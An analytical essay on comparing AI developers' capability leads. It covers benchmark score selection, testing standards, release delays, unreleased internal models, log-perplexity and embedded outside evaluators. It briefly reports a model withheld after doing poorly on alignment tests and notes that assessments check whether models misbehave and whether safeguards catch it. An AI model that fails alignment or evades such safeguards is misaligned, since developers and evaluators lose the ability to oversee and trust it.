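Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can also create a false lead. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 3 points. The best score will be about 4.6 points above the true level on average. If a rival with an equally good model tests one version and publishes the score, the first developer will appear to lead by about 4.6 points on average. Retesting the chosen version on new questions removes this advantage. If the versions differ in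 quality, choosing the best is legitimate, provided the developer releases that version. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. They raised it about Astra's launch, after Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. The Next Web reports that Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test doubled to 11.5%, at a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell. By themselves, the changes to Fable 5.1's score widened Astra's lead over it by almost ten points and then narrowed it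 by five.

These changes don't prove that OpenAI was manipulating the comparison. Two Anthropic scores on a medical test went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, while developers are still deciding on the model version, harness and grading. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which is a reason to doubt any announced lead of that size.

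Results that a developer didn't choose are a useful check. Astra and Opus 5 each scored 67 on an index of coding tests that Artificial Analysis ran, and Fable 5.1 led with 70.

### Identical conditions or best effort

One standard for a fair comparison is to give every system the same harness, budget and rules. Anyone can repeat such a test, and no developer gains from having more engineers to tune the setup. But the chosen conditions may suit one model's training better than another's, as deleting the reasoning did.

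The other standard is to compare each system at its best. METR moved towards this when it accepted OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex, the company's coding product, for outside testers. Best-effort tests come closer to what a skilled user can achieve, and they matter most for judging danger, since an attacker won't limit himself to a minimal harness. But nobody can show that a system has reached its best. The result also depends on how hard people tried, and a less popular model might never attract the same effort. According to Strands, Opus 5 went from 30% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 because outside engineers took an interest in it.

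Testing models under identical conditions is the better default for claims about which model is ahead, because readers can at least see and challenge the biases in those conditions. Best-effort testing, with a comparable amount of tuning for each system, is more appropriate for claims about what a developer's systems can do. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result. If the same model leads under both standards, the choice doesn't matter much. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is large on the generic harness but may vanish with better software, so anyone reporting that lead has to specify which standard they used.

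A fair comparison should disclose at least the following:

- the exact version of each model, and whether customers can use it
- the harness, including prompts, tools and what the model can remember
- the reasoning effort, the cost, any spending limit and the treatment of unfinished tasks
- which set of questions the testers used, and which developers could have seen them
- the scoring rule, including how many attempts involved cheating and how they counted
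- who ran and paid for the test, who hosted each open-weight model, and who could block publication
- how many versions and runs the testers tried, including those they left out, and how much the results varied

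## Systems that have not been released

However fair a test is, outsiders can run it only on systems they can access. Developers often use a new system internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and some systems are never released. A ranking of released models therefore shows which developer has the best public model, but another developer may have a better unreleased one.

### How release delays change the apparent lead

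Suppose developer A reaches a certain level of capability five months before developer B. A then waits seven months to release its system, while B waits one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the level internally | January | June |
| Release delay | 7 months | 1 month |
| Releases the system | August | July |

Anyone who goes by release dates will conclude that B is a month ahead. The general rule is

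apparent lead = true lead + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

The true lead is the time between the dates when the two developers first have a system at that level. A release delay is the time from the date a developer first has the system until customers can use it. In the example, A's apparent lead is 5 + 1 − 7 = −1 month.

Release dates give the right lead if both developers wait equally long, because the delays cancel out. But a change in release policy can look like a change in capability. If A cut its delay from seven months to two, its apparent lead would go from −1 month to 4 months, although nothing had changed in either company's research. The same applies to Amodei's remark that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by withholding Mythos for four months. A four-month hold by itself takes four months off the apparent lead, but it reduces the true lead only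 if it also slows down the company's next models.

A delay in release also hides part of the score lead, equal to the speed of progress multiplied by the length of the delay. At 15 points a year, a four-month delay hides 5 points, and at twice that speed it hides 10. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, an informal estimate of how far company insiders are ahead of everyone else, similarly warns that two months of inside information could be worth far more when progress is fast. Delays may also get longer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose system speeds up its own research has a strong reason to keep that system to itself.

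### What outsiders could know in recent cases

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, o3 has an ECI of 147.3, and the first model from another developer to reach that value was xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025. o3's lead was therefore 2.8 months counted from its release, or 6.6 months counted from its announcement. Grok 4's margin over o3 is far smaller than the error in either score, but the choice of date changes the lead by 3.8 months regardless of which rival is used.

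The longer figure assumes that the December version of o3 was as good as the April version, which Epoch AI scored. The model may have improved between December and April, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. The longer figure also counts o3 from its announcement but Grok 4 from its release, and xAI may also have had Grok 4 internally for months before releasing it.

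METR, AISI and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview under restricted access, while most customers couldn't use it. METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Such tests showed that Anthropic had a system at least that capable by the time they were run, but they couldn't show whether another company had an equally strong system that no outsider had seen.

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had a benchmark result, but Epoch AI's table marks it as "Unreleased" and gives no ECI. The table also has no value for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, so the blank probably reflects missing tests rather than secrecy. Either way, the co-mathematician can't affect Google's best score in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 156.6, however good it is. Its name suggests a specialised system, so a high score in mathematics would be weak evidence of Google's general position.

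In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so a correct proof of an open problem is good evidence that the model can produce one. But the manuscripts alone don't show how often the model failed, how much computing it used or how much help it had. A rival may also have a model that could solve the same problems but has never tried it on them.

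Less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, OpenAI withheld it on 28 September because it did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. A chart of releases will not include a model that is never released. If OpenAI later releases a better one, the chart will show the withheld model's advance and the new model's as happening on the same day. FutureSearch also reports that another unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, against 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. Both scores are secondhand, and results on one benchmark can't establish a general lead.

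Anthropic provides the most informative case so far. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had shared the scores of unreleased models for the assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by codename. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. There was also a model called "Unreleased 2022", so withholding systems isn't new.

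*Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 新智元, attributes the following scores to METR's report. They come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so they aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

| Model | Status in early November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | Unreleased | 178.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released | 174.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Released | 172.5 |

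Anthropic's best internal model was therefore 4.1 points above Opus 5.5. That lead would be about two and a half months if the index rises 20 points a year, and about seven weeks if it rises 30.

The unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast Anthropic is improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the pace at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR put it at 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. But the blogger Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, although the trend in public models could be described as a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, that description no longer fits once the internal models are included.

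### What developers report about themselves

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measurement that covers internal models as well as released ones. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing developers by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. With natural logarithms,

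log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 37% scores 0.99, and one that always gives it 47% scores 0.76.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to OpenAI, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when the score fell to around 0.76.

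Log-perplexity avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no harness, it doesn't saturate as an exam does, and a developer can apply it to a model long before release. But it is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 0.76 and 0.95. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data, since a model trained on more code will usually predict code better.

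A larger problem is that log-perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by training models to reason. Two developers with equal log-perplexity could therefore be years apart in capability. Mowshowitz also notes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. This is useful evidence about OpenAI's own progress, but Hindustan Times found no such figures from other companies, which couldn't test their models on OpenAI's private code.

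OpenAI chose the measure, the text and the date of publication. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, which makes it less likely that OpenAI published them only for advantage. But a developer's summary can differ from what it believes internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been literally true, but it gave readers a different impression from the private version.

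Outside review can catch weak reasoning in such reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular to a staff survey about model use, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Developers can also understate how far behind they are without saying anything false. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro was eight months. Neither estimate can include American companies' unreleased systems. If those companies wait longer before release than DeepSeek does, DeepSeek's true lag was longer than either estimate.

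### Tests before release

Government institutes can partly correct for this by testing models before their release. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, and other private testers. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

When an institute tests unreleased systems, the developer decides which ones to hand over and when, but the institute can choose the tests. It can also give the same tests to models from several companies, as AISI does with its cyber tasks. That makes institute results the best available evidence for comparing systems near release, but outsiders can still learn about a system long after its developer starts using it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often saw only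 the final checkpoint, shortly before release. If a company uses a model internally for six months before launch and gives it to an institute two weeks before launch, the institute gets it five and a half months after internal use began.

A company may also submit one model while it trains a better one. An institute could then compare two developers' latest submissions accurately and still rank the developers incorrectly. To avoid this, each company would have to submit its best internal system on the same dates, whether or not it planned to release it.

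### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

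METR's assessment of Anthropic's research shows what an outsider can learn with deep access. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff as well as scores, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the assessment began before the September promise and is separate from it.

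The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, and McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to say what kind of evidence was missing, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement. The assessment shows that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its released ones, but it doesn't cover other developers.

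OpenAI's programme started later and is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them purely internal, and OpenAI will decide on any request for more. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. It may not publish any results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

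This last restriction removes the results most relevant to whether OpenAI is ahead. The others are less strict as written. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. These assessments test whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would detect it, so even a full report might not contain a capability score.

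NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they meet. A company needs to screen people who will see its secrets, but the power to choose whom they talk to is harder to justify because it lets the company steer what they find.

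METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would be well placed to run the same tests on both companies' internal models. Neither company has announced such a comparison. METR's quarterly capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models.

### What staff say

Employees know about systems that no outsider has tested, but it is hard to measure a lead from what they say. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. A company also may not speed up as much as its individual employees do. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest, the researcher finishes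 the whole job less than twice as fast.

The employees who speak are also a selected group. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will share less, and companies differ in how freely their staff can talk. A company with many public hints about its internal models may simply have more talkative employees. Few people have used unreleased systems from two companies, so staff can seldom compare them.

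### When an internal model counts

Nobody appears to have published a systematic estimate of the gap between internal and released models across developers. One difficulty is deciding when the gap begins. A developer can reasonably object that a half-trained model is not yet a capability, because it may be unreliable, too expensive to run widely or impossible to use safely. It may need months of further training and testing before customers could use it, and calling that time a "delay" implies that the developer chose to wait when the work was necessary.

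The objection is strongest for checkpoints from early in training and much weaker once the company's own staff rely on the model. According to the Indian Express, the systems behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased internal models, so they were useful to the company before any customer had them. Internal use matters more than release in judging who will build the next generation of AI first, though it hardly matters to someone choosing which product to buy.

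GPT-6.1 Astra is an intermediate case. A model that does poorly on alignment tests may still be very capable, but a company that has to confine it gets less work out of it. A thief who stole the model's parameters would not have to follow those limits.

A workable rule is to date every developer's models by the same event. The day staff first use a model for ordinary work suits questions about research, and the public release date suits questions about products. The end of training is easier to date than first use, but it can come weeks before a model is useful. Using different events for different developers produces false leads, as with o3 and Grok 4.

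### Stating the lead as a range

Without the true delays, one can still work out what the lead would be under stated assumptions. Rearranging the rule gives

true lead = apparent lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

The lowest value combines the leader's shortest plausible delay with the follower's longest, and the highest value does the reverse.

| Comparison | Apparent lead | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | True lead |
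|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed models over best open-weight models | 4 months | 2 to 6 months | 0 to 3 months | 3 to 10 months |
| One closed developer over another | 1 month | 1 to 6 months | 1 to 6 months | −4 to 6 months |

The four-month lead is Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and all the delays are assumptions. There is some evidence that delays of several months happen. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, so its delay was at least three months. The delay for o3 was nearly four months, if the December version was already as good as the one OpenAI released. Neither case shows how long delays can be, and there is no similar evidence for developers of open-weight models.

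Under these assumptions, closed models remain ahead of open-weight ones, but the lead could be more than twice as long as it appears. Between two closed developers, the range of possible leads includes zero, so release dates don't show which one is ahead.

Such a range can be wider than necessary because it treats the two companies' delays as unrelated. If both companies spend about the same time on safety tests, their delays may be similar, even though outsiders know neither. If the delays differ by at most one month, an apparent lead of one month means a true lead of zero to two months. An evaluator with access to both companies could narrow the range by publishing only the difference between their delays, without revealing when either company trained a model.

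Analysts can also report how much longer than the leader a rival would need to have held back its system for the order to be reversed. This extra delay would have to exceed the apparent lead, which is much harder to believe when the lead is eight months than when it is one month.
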